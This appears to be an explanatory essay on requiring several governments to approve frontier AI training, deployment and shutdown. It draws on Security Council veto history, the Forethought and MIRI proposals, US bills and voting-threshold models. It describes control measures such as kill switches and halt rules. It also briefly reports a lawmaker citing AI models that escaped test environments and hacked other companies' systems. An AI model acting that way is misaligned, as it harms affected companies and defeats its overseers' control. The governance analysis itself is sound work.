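# Requiring several parties to approve high-stakes AI decisions, and what happens when they deadlock

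## How the Security Council's approval rule works

Under multi-party authorization, a decision takes effect only if several separate parties, called approvers, consent to it. Some proposals in AI governance would apply this rule to frontier AI, the most capable systems of the day. A company could then train, deploy or shut down a system only if several governments or organizations agreed. The aim is to prevent any one approver from making a dangerous choice alone.

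A party whose consent is required has a veto, meaning it can block a decision alone. The effect of a veto depends on the kind of decision. A veto over permissions, which let something such as a training run or a deployment go ahead, is a safeguard because one cautious government can hold back an unsafe system. But a veto over stop orders, which halt something already under way, lets one government with a stake in the system keep it running while all the others want it off. A single rule for both kinds of decision has both effects.

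One way to avoid vetoes is a k-of-n rule, which lets any k of the n approvers decide, for instance three out of five. The approvers can still deadlock, meaning that neither a proposal nor any substitute for it can win the approvals it needs. The outcome that the rules prescribe for a deadlock is called the default. Carrying out the decision without the required approval is called a bypass.

The UN Security Council has worked under a rule of this type since 1946. Its resolutions can bind every state in the UN. Five of its fifteen members are permanent and have a veto: China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States (the P5). The other ten serve two-year terms. The Council decides matters of war and peace, and its approvers include the governments that an international AI agreement would most need, although it was not designed to control a technology.

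### The rule, vote by vote

Under Article 27 of the UN Charter, the Security Council can make a substantive decision only if at least nine of its fifteen members vote in favor and none of its five permanent members votes against. A resolution with fourteen votes in favor therefore fails if the remaining member is permanent and votes against it.

In practice, the second condition allows permanent members to abstain, although Article 27(3) reads as if all five must vote yes. It requires nine votes "including the concurring votes of the permanent members". Some summaries do state the rule as requiring five yes votes, including *Research note on the UN Charter*, a rough historical note by van der Merwe and Hadshar written with AI governance in mind. According to the United Nations' *Voting System*, a permanent member that does not fully agree with a resolution but does not wish to veto it may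 abstain, and the resolution passes if it has nine votes. A permanent member's government can therefore let a decision through without endorsing it, and need not explain to its own public why it voted for something it dislikes.

A resolution needs nine of the Council's fifteen votes, and any of the five permanent members can veto it. If all five abstain, the ten elected members can pass a resolution alone. Any seven members, permanent or not, can defeat one by withholding their votes, since at most eight votes in favor remain. A permanent member's "no" vote counts as a veto only if the draft would otherwise have passed. In October 2026, the Council rejected a Russian draft on Western Sahara by three votes to one, with eleven abstentions. The only vote against was American, but Lederer (2026) pointed out in *Rival US and Russia resolutions on disputed Western Sahara are defeated* that the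 United States did not need its veto.

Procedural decisions are an exception. They also need nine votes, but a permanent member cannot veto them. The United Nations' *Article 27*, an official study of the Council's voting up to 1954, lists the decisions that members accepted as procedural without objection: putting an item on the agenda or taking it off, the order of items, adjourning a meeting, and the conduct of business. Members disagreed about other cases. In July 1946 the Council voted nine to one, with one abstention, to let Canada take part in a discussion of the first report of the UN's Atomic Energy Commission. The Soviet Union voted against and claimed that the matter was not procedural, which would have made its vote a veto. The Council's president invited Canada to the table anyway. A similar dispute arose in September 1950 over an invitation to the People's Republic of China,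 which did not yet hold China's seat. Two permanent members voted against, and the Council again treated the matter as procedural. Whoever classifies a decision therefore has some control over whether it can be vetoed. An AI scheme that exempted "routine" or "technical" decisions from its approval rule would need to settle in advance who decides which decisions qualify.

Article 27(3) contains one more limit. A state that is party to a dispute must abstain when the Council votes on the dispute's peaceful settlement. The duty does not extend to sanctions or military force, so a permanent member can always veto coercive measures against itself. Even the narrow duty has lain dormant for decades, as Security Council Report's *In Hindsight* (2026) notes. (Security Council Report is a research organization that follows the Council's work.)

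### Why five states have a veto

In the League of Nations, created in 1920, any member of the League's Council could block action, and this unanimity requirement led to gridlock. When the UN was being designed, the major powers and several other countries wanted to limit the power to block to a few states. Security Council Report's *Living with the Veto* (2026) describes the veto of the five permanent members as a reduction in the number of vetoes compared with the League. At Yalta in February 1945, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom and the United States agreed that permanent members would have a veto on substantive matters.

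Smaller states opposed this at the San Francisco conference later that year. Some argued that the veto violated the sovereign equality of states. Some also thought that naming the permanent members in the Charter would leave the UN unable to adapt when power shifted. That objection has held up, since the permanent members are still the five named in 1945. Several states also objected to extending the veto to the peaceful settlement of disputes, which put no country's soldiers at risk.

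The objectors to the veto lost because the great powers would not join without it. Tom Connally, a US senator in the American delegation, told them that they could go home and report that they had defeated the veto, but they could also say, "We tore up the Charter!" He then tore up his copy of the draft. The sponsoring governments argued more formally that they could not be expected to take on a duty to act, in a matter as serious as peace and security, because of a decision they had not agreed to. This argument was stronger in 1945 than it is now, because the founders imagined that the UN would have serious forces of its own, contributed by members. Without a veto, a great power might have found its troops committed to a war it opposed.

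Van der Merwe and Hadshar conclude that some form of veto was almost inevitable. The great powers controlled the drafting and could reject amendments from smaller countries. The US Congress insisted on a veto, and if the United States had one, the Soviet Union had to have one too. Other features look to them more like accidents. France got its seat largely because Britain wanted another European power on the Council, and the French had to be persuaded to accept it. The veto's wide scope owed much to habits formed in the first few years, although the Cold War probably made those habits likely. Van der Merwe and Hadshar spent twenty hours on their note, and no specialist has reviewed it, but its main conclusion matches the longer account by Security Council Report. If van der Merwe and Hadshar are right, anyone drafting an AI agreement for the same states should expect them to demand a veto,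 and will have more room to negotiate its scope than its existence.

### Paralysis or safety valve

People who argue that the veto paralyzes the Council usually cite Syria. Since the civil war there began in 2011, Russia has vetoed 18 draft resolutions on it, and China also vetoed ten of those. By the war's fifth year, more than 250,000 people had died. Security Council Report calls the Council's response to the war "feckless" and blames careless use of the veto over the decades for "enormous human suffering".

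A veto does not always end in deadlock, though. In July 2022 Russia vetoed a draft on the UN mechanism for bringing aid across Syria's borders, despite thirteen votes in favor. Russia's rival text won only two votes. Four days later the Council adopted a third text with twelve votes in favor and none against. In that case the veto was part of a negotiation. A year later Russia again vetoed a draft on the mechanism that had thirteen votes in favor, and its own text again won two, but no third text followed. A list of vetoes records both episodes the same way, although only the second ended in deadlock.

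Vetoes did not always stop the Council from acting on a subject. Britain vetoed seven drafts on Southern Rhodesia (now Zimbabwe) in the 1960s and 1970s, and Britain, France and the United States together vetoed ten on South Africa and Namibia between 1974 and 1981. During those decades, the Council imposed an arms embargo and then comprehensive economic sanctions on Southern Rhodesia, and an arms embargo on South Africa. But it created no other sanctions regimes during the Cold War.

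Defenders of the veto say it lets the permanent members restrain one another from what they regard as overreach, and spares the Council from ordering action against a great power that would resist by force. They also argue that it gives each of the five a reason to stay in the United Nations. Defenders and critics can cite the same vote. When Russia vetoed a resolution on Ukraine in February 2022, just after its invasion, the Council could do nothing for Ukraine, but it also did not commit its members to a confrontation with Russia.

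The evidence that the veto acts as a safety valve, keeping great powers in the UN, is weaker than the evidence that it causes paralysis, mainly because nobody can observe a UN without a veto. The five powers with a veto have all stayed in. By contrast, the United States never joined the League of Nations, Germany left it in 1933, and the League expelled the Soviet Union after the invasion of Finland. But Germany left even though its seat on the League's Council let it block decisions. Its exit suggests that a veto is not enough to keep a great power in an agreement, though it may be necessary to bring one in.

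### The record in numbers

Published veto totals differ because only some include two vetoes cast in private meetings, in 1953 and 1996, on the choice of a Secretary-General. The official records do not name the states that cast them, though the Soviet Union and the United States later acknowledged one each. Security Council Report counts 320 vetoes up to the end of 2025, including these two. The *Overview of vetoes cast from 1946 to present* (2026) also gives 320, but it leaves out the two private vetoes and runs to April 7, 2026.

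The figures in the table exclude the two private vetoes. They combine the April total with three vetoes from later in 2026. Russia and China each cast one on September 17 against extending a panel of experts on Iran sanctions (Lederer, *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts to keep monitoring*, 2026). Russia cast the third on October 30 against an American draft on Western Sahara that had eleven votes in favor (Xinhua, *Security Council fails to renew mandate of UN mission for Western Sahara*, 2026). No later veto appears in news coverage up to early December.

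| Permanent member | All vetoes | On applications for UN membership | On other matters | Since 1990 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union / Russia | 158 | 51 | 107 | 44 |
| United States | 94 | 7 | 87 | 27 |
| United Kingdom | 30 | 0 | 30 | 0 |
| China | 23 | 2 | 21 | 20 |
| France | 18 | 0 | 18 | 0 |
| Total | 323 | 60 | 263 | 91 |

The membership column matters when comparing countries because almost a third of Soviet and Russian vetoes blocked applicants from joining the UN. Most of these vetoes came between 1946 and 1961, and some countries applied several times and were vetoed each time. Sievers and Daws (2025) argue in *Veto statistics adjusted to show votes on issues of international peace* that the raw total therefore overstates how often Moscow blocked action on peace and security. Without the membership vetoes, the gap between Russia and the United States shrinks from 64 vetoes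 to 20.

The countries that use the veto most have changed with the balance of opinion in the UN. While most member states leaned towards the West, up to 1965, the Soviet Union vetoed often and the United States never did. Decolonization changed the membership, and the United States cast its first veto in March 1970. It has vetoed more than any other member since, most often to protect Israel. Britain and France last used their vetoes in December 1989, when they joined the United States in blocking a condemnation of the American invasion of Panama. China rarely vetoed for decades, but since 2007 it has cast 17 vetoes, all together with Russia.

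The 1990s were the quietest decade, with ten vetoed drafts. The Soviet Union and then Russia cast no vetoes between March 1984 and April 1994, and after the Cold War few states were willing or able to oppose the United States. From 1990 to 2014, permanent members cast 36 vetoes on 30 drafts, by Security Council Report's count, which appears to include the private veto of 1996. From 2015 to 2024, they cast 47 vetoes on 37 drafts, so the number of drafts blocked per year rose from 1.2 to 3.7. Syria accounts for a good part of the rise, with 14 of the 37 drafts, but the rate still roughly doubles without the Syrian drafts, from about one a year to 2.3. Seven drafts were blocked in 2024, the most since 1986. Three have been blocked so far in 2026, with five vetoes in total.

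The blocked drafts include both permissions and stop orders. An application for UN membership is a request for permission. The draft on Gaza that the United States vetoed in September 2025 was close to a stop order, since its central demand was an immediate and permanent ceasefire. The draft that China and Russia vetoed in April 2026 was also close to one, since it included a demand that Iran immediately stop attacking commercial ships (Gaston 2026, *General Assembly Engagement on Peace and Security in the 80th Session*). In both cases, the violence was already under way, and the veto blocked a binding order to stop it.

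### Vetoes that nobody casts

All these figures undercount blocking because they omit the pocket veto, in which the threat of a veto keeps a proposal from reaching a vote. Sponsors who expect a permanent member to vote "no" often don't put a draft forward. Security Council Report also uses the term when the threat forces sponsors to change a draft substantially before it comes to a vote.

Pocket vetoes date back to at least 1947 and 1948, when the Council sometimes did not go ahead with a vote on new members because a permanent member's "no" was predictable, according to the United Nations study. They are very hard to count because a draft leaves a written trace only if someone circulates it as a Council document, and sponsors mostly do that when they expect it to pass. Diplomats' accounts sometimes reveal explicit threats. Implicit threats are harder to establish, and two people in the same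 conversation may disagree on whether there was one. Security Council Report has proposed that a think tank or university keep a systematic register of veto threats, recording the content of each draft and how the permanent member conveyed its objection.

The missing cases also make the trend harder to interpret. Sievers and Daws attribute the increase in divisive votes since 2000 partly to members being less willing to hide the Council's divisions from the public. If so, some recent vetoes would have been pocket vetoes in an earlier period, and the true amount of blocking has risen less than the number of vetoes, though nobody can say how much less. An AI approval body that logged only its formal votes would likewise miss the cases in which a developer or a government gave up before asking for approval.

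A pocket veto also avoids the publicity that a real veto now brings. Since 2022, the UN General Assembly has had to meet after each veto, but it doesn't have to meet after a threat of one. Some of the most consequential blocking may therefore be missing from the tables. For example, NATO intervened in Kosovo in 1999 without the Council's authorization because its members expected Russia, and possibly China, to veto it, so neither country had to cast a veto.

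## Proposals for shared approval of frontier AI

The Security Council's approval rule covers nearly all of its substantive decisions. A rule for AI could be more selective, so its designers must first choose which decisions need shared approval and who must give it. Two groups of researchers have made these choices in detail. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) proposes an "Intelsat for AGI", in which the United States and eight allies would build advanced AI together. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organization concerned with the risk of human extinction from AI. Their *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition to stop anyone from building superintelligence.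 No government has adopted either plan, and Forethought's author calls the note work in progress.

### The case for sharing the decision

Forethought wants shared approval mainly to keep any one country from controlling artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the author defines as AI that can do essentially every economically useful task that people do, at lower cost. A government that controlled AGI alone might use it to set up a dictatorship, which might extend to the whole world if superintelligence followed. The author expects a coalition of democracies to be safer than a single democracy because each member would fear the others' power and insist on checks. The author adds that few leaders of democracies want to become autocrats, so the median leader in a coalition is less likely to want this than a leader picked at random. That argument holds only for decisions the median leader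 can influence, and under the plan the United States would make most decisions alone.

Forethought also lists drawbacks. A joint project could be more bureaucratic than an American one, and so fall behind competitors or handle a dangerous system incompetently. Secrets would be harder to keep with more governments involved. On the other hand, pooled resources might give the project a longer lead over its rivals, which it could use to pause for a few months at critical moments. The author tentatively concludes that an international project is the best feasible option, but is unsure whether well-regulated private companies would do better.

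Scher and colleagues worry more about the AI itself than about who owns it. They think nobody knows how to make a superintelligence (AI substantially smarter than people at all cognitive tasks) act in humanity's interests. The danger would be much the same whoever built it, so they argue that a halt must cover every country. They estimate that an American pause alone would gain about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. A pause by both countries, without enforcement elsewhere, would probably gain a couple of years. Neither government would take the other's word that it had stopped, so each needs a way to check, which joint approval of training runs provides.

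### Intelsat for AGI

Forethought's plan draws heavily on Intelsat, the international project that built the first global satellite communications network. Five of the nine founders would be the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share sensitive intelligence. The other four would be the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, on which the supply of advanced chips depends. Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips, but the author leaves it out of the founding group to improve the chances that China will join. China could buy a stake as an ordinary member, but the author assumes that the United States would not accept it as a founder. The author concedes that the founding group is "unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population", but defends it as perhaps the only feasible alternative to a single country making all the decisions.

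Votes are based on shares in the project. The United States gets 52%, the other eight founders get 15% between them, and 10% goes to countries in good standing, roughly those that agree not to train frontier models themselves. Other countries and companies can buy the remaining 23%, but companies get no votes. Most matters need only a simple majority, so the United States can decide them alone. Major decisions need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders.

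The major decisions include deploying a model, releasing its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model and let anyone with enough computing power run it), and setting its alignment targets (the basic aims and limits that its developers train it to follow). A draft treaty at the end of the note adds several more, including the choice of company to do the work, the exclusion of would-be members, enforcement, and amendments to the treaty. But the draft treaty requires only two-thirds of the votes for major decisions and does not mention the separate two-thirds majority of founders. This may be an oversight, but it would remove the only count in which New Zealand and the United States have equal weight.

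The list of major decisions is short because, according to Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026), most of the benefits of an international project come from giving other countries real influence over a few decisions. If the United States runs everything else from day to day, it has less reason to refuse the arrangement, and the project is less likely to get stuck in bureaucracy.

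Member countries would need the project's approval to allow a training run outside the project of more than 10²⁷ operations (the arithmetic steps that computers perform during training). They would also have to accept oversight to check that the new system was not learning to automate AI research. Approving such a run is not on the list, so the American government could approve an American company's run with its own votes. It is less clear whether the list covers withdrawing a model. The main text lists "deployment decisions", which might include withdrawal, but the draft treaty lists only when to deploy. Under either reading, the other members could not outvote an American government that wanted to keep a model running. They would have to rely on the kill switches that the plan puts in the project's data centers.

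The author prefers this plan to a project led by the UN because it is more feasible, involves fewer concessions to authoritarian countries, and is less vulnerable to stalemate in the Security Council. The rise in vetoes since 2015 gives some support to the concern about stalemate. However, Forethought's plan avoids a Russian or Chinese veto mainly by leaving Russia and China out of the founding group. The author acknowledges that the project would therefore have less legitimacy than one led by the UN, and that China would be less likely to take part, which could lead to a race or a conflict. To discourage this, countries in good standing would get a share of the profits, access to some of the project's AI, and a promise that members will not use AI to violate their sovereignty. Members would cut all other countries off from trade in AI.

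The plan also has an end date, unlike the permanent seats on the Security Council. Members would have to replace the interim rules with definitive ones within five years after AGI is developed or by 2045, whichever came first. The author wants to avoid locking in major decisions where possible. Still, the definitive rules would need the consent of a government that had held a majority of the votes for years.

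### A halt led by the United States and China

The agreement that Scher and colleagues drafted would regulate training runs by how much computation they use. Countries that join would ban any run above 10²⁴ operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need approval, and smaller ones would not. Sixteen H100s, Nvidia chips that together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would take around a week to perform 10²² operations. The threshold for the ban is about a third of the computation used to train DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in mid-2025. Scher and colleagues would rather base the limits on what a system can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training, so they use computation as a proxy.

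The country hosting a training run in the middle band would first report it to a technical body, along with all the training code, access to all the training data and an estimate of the run's size. Inspectors from the United States and China would then check at the facility that the code uses only techniques on an approved list. Training could start only after both countries' inspectors approved it in writing, and either side could refuse or demand changes. The same rule would apply wherever the run took place. If Brazil joined, a Brazilian university would need American and Chinese approval, and Brazil's own government would have no say in the decision.

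An Executive Council, which at first has only the United States and China as members, oversees the technical body. It sets policy, adopts the budget and appoints the technical body's head. The council's own initiatives require consensus, and each member can veto the technical body's decisions. Scher and colleagues keep the council small because they think no AI agreement can work without these two countries, and because an agreement is easier to adapt when few parties have to approve changes. They leave open who else might join, but expect other powerful states, including the remaining permanent members of the Security Council, to sign only if the terms suit their interests. Under a consensus rule, giving any of these states a council seat would add another veto.

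Under the draft, the technical body can order a pause if monitoring turns up worrying capabilities during a training run. But each council member can veto pauses as well as permissions, so the United States or China could cancel a pause on a run by one of its own companies. Letting pauses stand unless both governments agreed to lift them would fix this weakness without changing anything else in the agreement.

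The technical body can also exempt activities that its head considers safe, such as work on medical technology or self-driving vehicles, and may let them exceed the 10²⁴ limit. Scher and colleagues name the official who decides what is exempt and let either government veto the choice, which avoids disputes like the Security Council's over which decisions are procedural.

### Membership, scope and speed

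| | Intelsat for AGI (Forethought) | US–China agreement (Scher and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Build AGI jointly, ahead of others | Keep anyone from building superintelligence |
| Approvers | Nine founders and other investing countries | The United States and China |
| China's position | Outsider or ordinary member | Approver with a veto |
| Main decisions that need shared approval | Deployment, release of weights, alignment targets | Training runs of 10²² to 10²⁴ operations, changes to the rules |
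| Approval needed | Two-thirds of votes and two-thirds of founders | Both governments |
| Limits on training | Approval needed above 10²⁷ operations outside the project | Ban above 10²⁴ operations |

A country could not carry out both plans at once. Forethought's threshold for outside approval is a thousand times higher than the level at which Scher and colleagues would ban training, and Forethought wants the project to fund training runs three or ten times larger than would otherwise happen. The Forethought author accepts that this would bring AGI sooner, but thinks it is worth it to give the developers more control over when to stop and start.

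The plans also place shared approval at different points in a system's life. In Forethought's plan, the founders would jointly decide whether to deploy a model that already exists. Scher and colleagues want the decision to come before training, because once a dangerous system exists, governments must also control how people use it, which takes more invasive measures. Their draft has no general approval step for deploying permitted models, so a model trained within the limits could go into use without further consent unless the technical body stepped in, even if the model turned out to be more capable than the inspectors expected.

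Neither membership list is clearly better. Forethought's gives several smaller countries a say but does not bind the United States' strongest competitor. Scher and colleagues' list binds both leading countries but gives other countries no vote on the rules they would follow. They expect nearly all other states to join anyway, for security and access to AI infrastructure or because of sanctions. They may be realistic about power, but a similar complaint about sovereign equality came up at San Francisco in 1945, when smaller states could at least compete for six elected seats on the Security Council.

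Forethought's plan would settle ordinary business quickly, since one government can decide it. A contested deployment would take longer, because the United States would have to win over at least five other founders. The US–China agreement has only two approvers, so it could move quickly whenever they agreed, and the technical body could make some urgent changes on its own for thirty days. The inspections are more likely to cause delays. Every run in the middle band needs inspectors from both countries on site, so the work grows with the number of applicants, and the article on training sets no deadline for the inspectors' answer. An inspector could therefore block a run by never answering, which would be harder to prove than a refusal. A designer could limit this by requiring written reasons within a fixed number of days.

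### Approval by one government

A simpler alternative to shared approval is to let one government decide. The United States already does this informally. In 2026, at the government's request, OpenAI first released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. The administration cleared a broad launch in July. The Center for American Progress, a think tank, describes this as formalizing government approval for public releases of frontier models.

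Members of Congress now want to put such a power into law through three proposals, none of which has been enacted. Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on December 3, 2026, according to a press release carried by Targeted News Service. It would require developers to get the government's approval before releasing an advanced model. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) calls this a full licensing regime and compares it with the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from two Democrats and a Republican in the House. The draft would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models against official safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block the release of a model that seemed unacceptably dangerous. A third bill, the FRONTIER Act, would also let the government block dangerous models, but it sets no binding federal safety standards.

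Under the SAFE AI Act, evaluators would test a model before the company used it internally as well as before it went to customers. A license for public release would not cover a company's use of an unreleased model to automate its own research. The bill would also let a federal agency, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, require limits on how fast capabilities grow and set minimum levels of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think the agency could use these powers to ban fully automated AI research. Their main complaint is that most of the bill's measures, apart from emergency powers to halt a model, would start only after 18 months.

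A national regulator does not have to bargain with other governments, and it can enforce its decisions through its own courts. The three American bills are closer to adoption than either international plan, if only because fewer governments have to agree to them. But the bills do little about the dangers that led Forethought and MIRI to propose shared approval. The American government could still approve a dangerous system because it wanted the system for itself, and no other government could block the decision. Chinese developers would also not need a license to train or release a model in China.

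American states might still add approvers, since none of the bills overrides stronger state laws. Representative Sara Jacobs, a sponsor of the SAFE AI Act, calls it "a floor – not a ceiling". A state could in principle require its own approval before a company deployed a model there, so the company would need consent from two authorities. That could slow a deployment, but it would not give other countries a say.

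### Why the United States and China would refuse today

In *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a paper for the London think tank Chatham House, Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) argue that neither of the two leading AI countries, the United States and China, could accept an enforceable international agreement at present. Many of the largest AI companies are American, and the United States has no incentive to constrain them through a treaty when it can regulate them at home. China cannot accept inspections that would give outsiders access to confidential model weights and training processes. Both governments also see AI as a contest for national advantage, in which any limit might help the other side.

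The objection they attribute to China applies to the MIRI draft, which would require a Chinese company to disclose its training code and data to the technical body and hand over copies of the trained model on request, with American inspectors at the facility. The draft forbids inspectors to take data away and requires the technical body to log its staff's access, which would reduce the exposure but not eliminate it. American companies would face the same demands from Chinese inspectors. Scher and colleagues admit that the agreement risks leaking sensitive information and gives up the American lead, and that the political will for it does not yet exist.

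Forethought's plan mostly avoids the Chinese objection because it does not need China to join, but it still faces the American one. The United States would have to let eight smaller countries hold up the deployment of its most valuable technology and share the profits with them. The author argues that, in return, partners would share the cost, their scientists would be more willing to take part, and the United States would get priority for scarce chips. If these inducements were not enough, the partners could threaten to withhold chips and chipmaking machines, or to sell them to China.

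These threats are the weakest part of the plan. The author wants a small group of democracies to form a coalition first and then bargain with Washington together. But Wilkinson and colleagues describe governments as anxious about their access to frontier technology and reluctant to regulate. Britain, which would be one of the founders, had concentrated on attracting American investment. Forethought's author accepts that many of the threats are far from likely today, but expects governments to act differently if they believe that AGI is close and that missing out could leave them powerless. The author also thinks the threats need not be very credible, because the plan requires little of the United States. But weaker requirements would also do less to restrain American power, and restraining it was the main reason for sharing the decision.

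The American position has shifted somewhat since March 2026, when Wilkinson and colleagues described a government that preferred to shield the industry from any regulation. In July, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies, including chief executives and chief scientists, signed a statement called *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to pace automated AI development, according to the Office of Rep. Whitesides. The bills that followed in Congress show that some American politicians now accept strong limits on the industry. But choosing a national regulator is also what Wilkinson and colleagues said the United States could do instead of signing a treaty.

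### What a crisis could change

Wilkinson and colleagues think a disaster could break the deadlock. It might be a chain of AI failures in financial markets, the misuse of autonomous weapons, or a loss of control over an AI system. Such a crisis would leave governments less time to decide, weaken vetoes and make cooperation look necessary. They cite as precedents the Chernobyl accident of 1986, which led to international norms on nuclear safety, and the financial crisis of 2007–08, which led to stricter international rules for banks. They treat the disjointed response to COVID-19 as a warning that a crisis may not produce good rules.

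The precedents for both proposals support a more modest prediction than either proposal needs. After Chernobyl and the financial crisis, governments agreed to adopt common standards and share more information, but they did not let foreign governments veto their decisions to start reactors or license banks. An AI disaster might similarly lead governments to adopt common safety tests and require accident reports, while each government kept the final decision.

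A crisis also puts different pressure on different approvers. When Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, it vetoed the UN Security Council's response. Similarly, if an AI system belonging to a government or a company it favored had caused the damage, that government would have the strongest motive to block a stop order.

Smaller incidents have already influenced American lawmakers. The sponsors of the SAFE AI Act cite recent AI incidents and propose a national response in a press release from the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). Jacobs mentions models that broke out of test environments and hacked other companies' systems.

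If Scher and colleagues are right about superintelligence, relying on a crisis is also risky, because humanity might not recover from the first serious failure. They suggest building up to the full agreement in stages, starting with transparency and confidence-building measures that governments might accept sooner. Wilkinson and colleagues also want governments to prepare, with treaty texts they can adopt quickly, agreed limits on unacceptable risks, and AI safety institutes with a formal mandate to respond to a crisis. Forethought's author similarly drafted a treaty that no government had asked for, because political feeling could change suddenly and leave leaders little time to work out the details.

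## How many parties should have to agree

Any treaty text that governments prepare in advance has to say how many approvals a decision needs. Requiring more approvals keeps out more dangerous systems, but also more safe ones. Economists have studied this trade-off in organizations that choose between investment projects. *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1986) compares hierarchies, where a project goes ahead only if every level approves it, with polyarchies, where approval from any one member is enough. *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1988) adds the cases in between, committees that accept a project when at least k of their n members approve it.

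### Votes to start and votes to stop

If each approver votes yes with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least k of n vote yes is

P = Σ C(n, j) × pʲ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʲ, summed over j from k to n,

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to pick j approvers out of n.

Suppose five governments must decide whether a company may deploy a new AI system. Each independently approves a safe system with probability 0.9 and a dangerous one with probability 0.2 (both figures are invented). Under a four-of-five rule, a safe system passes if exactly four governments approve (5 × 0.9⁴ × 0.1 = 0.328) or all five do (0.9⁵ = 0.590), a total probability of about 92%. The table gives the results for every threshold.

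| Yes votes needed | Each votes yes with probability 0.9 | Each votes yes with probability 0.2 | Probability 0.9, but one government always refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 of 5 | 59% | 0.03% | 0% |
| 4 of 5 | 92% | 0.7% | 66% |
| 3 of 5 | 99% | 5.8% | 95% |
| 2 of 5 | 99.95% | 26% | 99.6% |
| 1 of 5 | 99.999% | 67% | 99.99% |

Requiring four of five parties to agree looks like a reasonable compromise for granting a permission. Compared with unanimity, it lets through another third of the safe systems, but raises the share of dangerous systems that pass from about 3 in 10,000 to 70 in 10,000. Requiring three of five would let through almost every safe system, but also about one dangerous system in 17.

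Suppose the same governments vote on a stop order for a system that is already running. Each votes to halt with probability 0.9 in a real emergency and 0.2 in a false alarm. The percentages are the same as for approvals, but if all five had to agree, they would miss 41% of real emergencies. If any one government could order a halt, they would miss almost none, but they would also halt the system in 67% of false alarms. If two of the five had to agree, they would miss about one emergency in 2,000 and halt the system in 26% of false alarms. Approvals and stop orders therefore need different thresholds. A scheme with only two approvers, such as the proposed US–China agreement, has fewer thresholds to choose from. If both must agree, they would approve 81% of safe systems and 4% of dangerous ones, and they would fail to order a halt in 19% of emergencies.

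Parties can raise false alarms in good faith. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) modeled parties who all want the common good but make random errors in judging whether an action would help. When any one of them can act alone, the action goes ahead if the most optimistic party favors it. In one of their examples, four parties are enough to give a harmful action about a 50% chance of going ahead. When any one party can block an action, one party's error can stop a beneficial one, and the paper points out that some Security Council vetoes may be honest errors of this kind. It advises parties to demand stronger evidence before acting alone, and more of it as the number of parties grows. A government with the power to halt a system could follow this advice without any change to the rules.

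Tsebelis (2000), in *Veto Players and Institutional Analysis*, defines a veto player as any person or body whose agreement is needed to change the status quo. With more veto players, or a higher voting threshold, fewer proposals can replace the status quo. This favors caution when the parties are deciding whether to start an AI system, because the system stays unused unless they agree. When they are deciding whether to stop a running system, the same rule makes it harder to shut down. A designer who wants caution in both cases should therefore require many votes to start a system and few to stop it.

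*Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) follows this pattern. The board it proposes would decide lower-risk, reversible matters by simple majority and consequential, possibly irreversible ones by supermajority. But any member of staff who feared an imminent and extreme risk could trigger an initial halt, and longer pauses would need approval from increasingly senior people. False alarms would then be less disruptive, because most of the resulting halts would be short. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) makes a related distinction for flexHEGs, which are proposed devices on AI chips that would enforce rules signed by agreed approvers. Each approver might have a veto over the rules for research chips but not for chips that run deployed systems.

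### How bad each mistake is

The best threshold also depends on how common dangerous systems are and how much harm they do. Sah and Stiglitz combine these in one number, β. For a permission, β is the chance that a system is dangerous times the harm from approving it, divided by the chance that it is safe times the benefit from approving it. For each possible number of yes votes, a designer then divides the chance that a safe system gets that number by the chance that a dangerous one does. With the invented figures, this ratio is 1.4 for three yes votes out of five, 51 for four, and 1,845 for five. The best threshold is the smallest number of yes votes for which the ratio is at least β.

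If one in ten systems put to a vote is dangerous, requiring four of five yes votes is best when approving a dangerous system does between 13 and 460 times as much harm as approving a safe one does good. Unanimity is best when the ratio is between 460 and roughly 16,600. Above that, even five yes votes are too weak as evidence, and the governments should refuse every application until they have better tests. Anyone who thinks a system could end humanity would put the ratio far above 16,600. The MIRI researchers' draft is consistent with this reasoning, since it bans the largest training runs outright and leaves only smaller ones to a vote.

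The same method applies to stop orders. If nine alarms in ten are false, requiring two of five governments to agree is best when missing a real emergency is about 230 to 8,200 times as harmful as a needless halt. At higher ratios, it is best to let any one government halt the system. Nobody can estimate these ratios precisely, but the ranges are wide, so a rough estimate may be enough to choose a rule.

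Sah and Stiglitz also show that the threshold should rise as a committee grows, but by less than the number of members added. A scheme that requires unanimity therefore becomes too strict as it grows. With nine governments of the same quality, only 39% of safe systems would get unanimous approval. If the threshold stayed at four, each new member would make approval easier for both safe and dangerous systems.

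These results depend on Sah and Stiglitz's assumption that committee members all want the same thing and disagree only because they have different information. That assumption fits a company better than a group of governments.

### Governments that refuse or bargain

One government might refuse every application, perhaps because a rival's company made the system. If the other four keep voting as before, no safe system passes under unanimity, 66% pass when four of five must approve, and 95% pass when three must (see the last column of the table). Requiring four of five is thus a poor defense against a determined opponent, because the other four must then all agree. Tsebelis describes the same effect in parliaments. If one party in six votes against everything, a rule that requires four of the six in effect requires four of the other five. Absences have a similar effect when the rules require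 a share of all members. If a third of the members are away, a majority of all members amounts to three-quarters of those present.

If the government whose system is running refuses every stop order, a two-of-five rule would still halt the system in 99.6% of real emergencies and 18% of false alarms.

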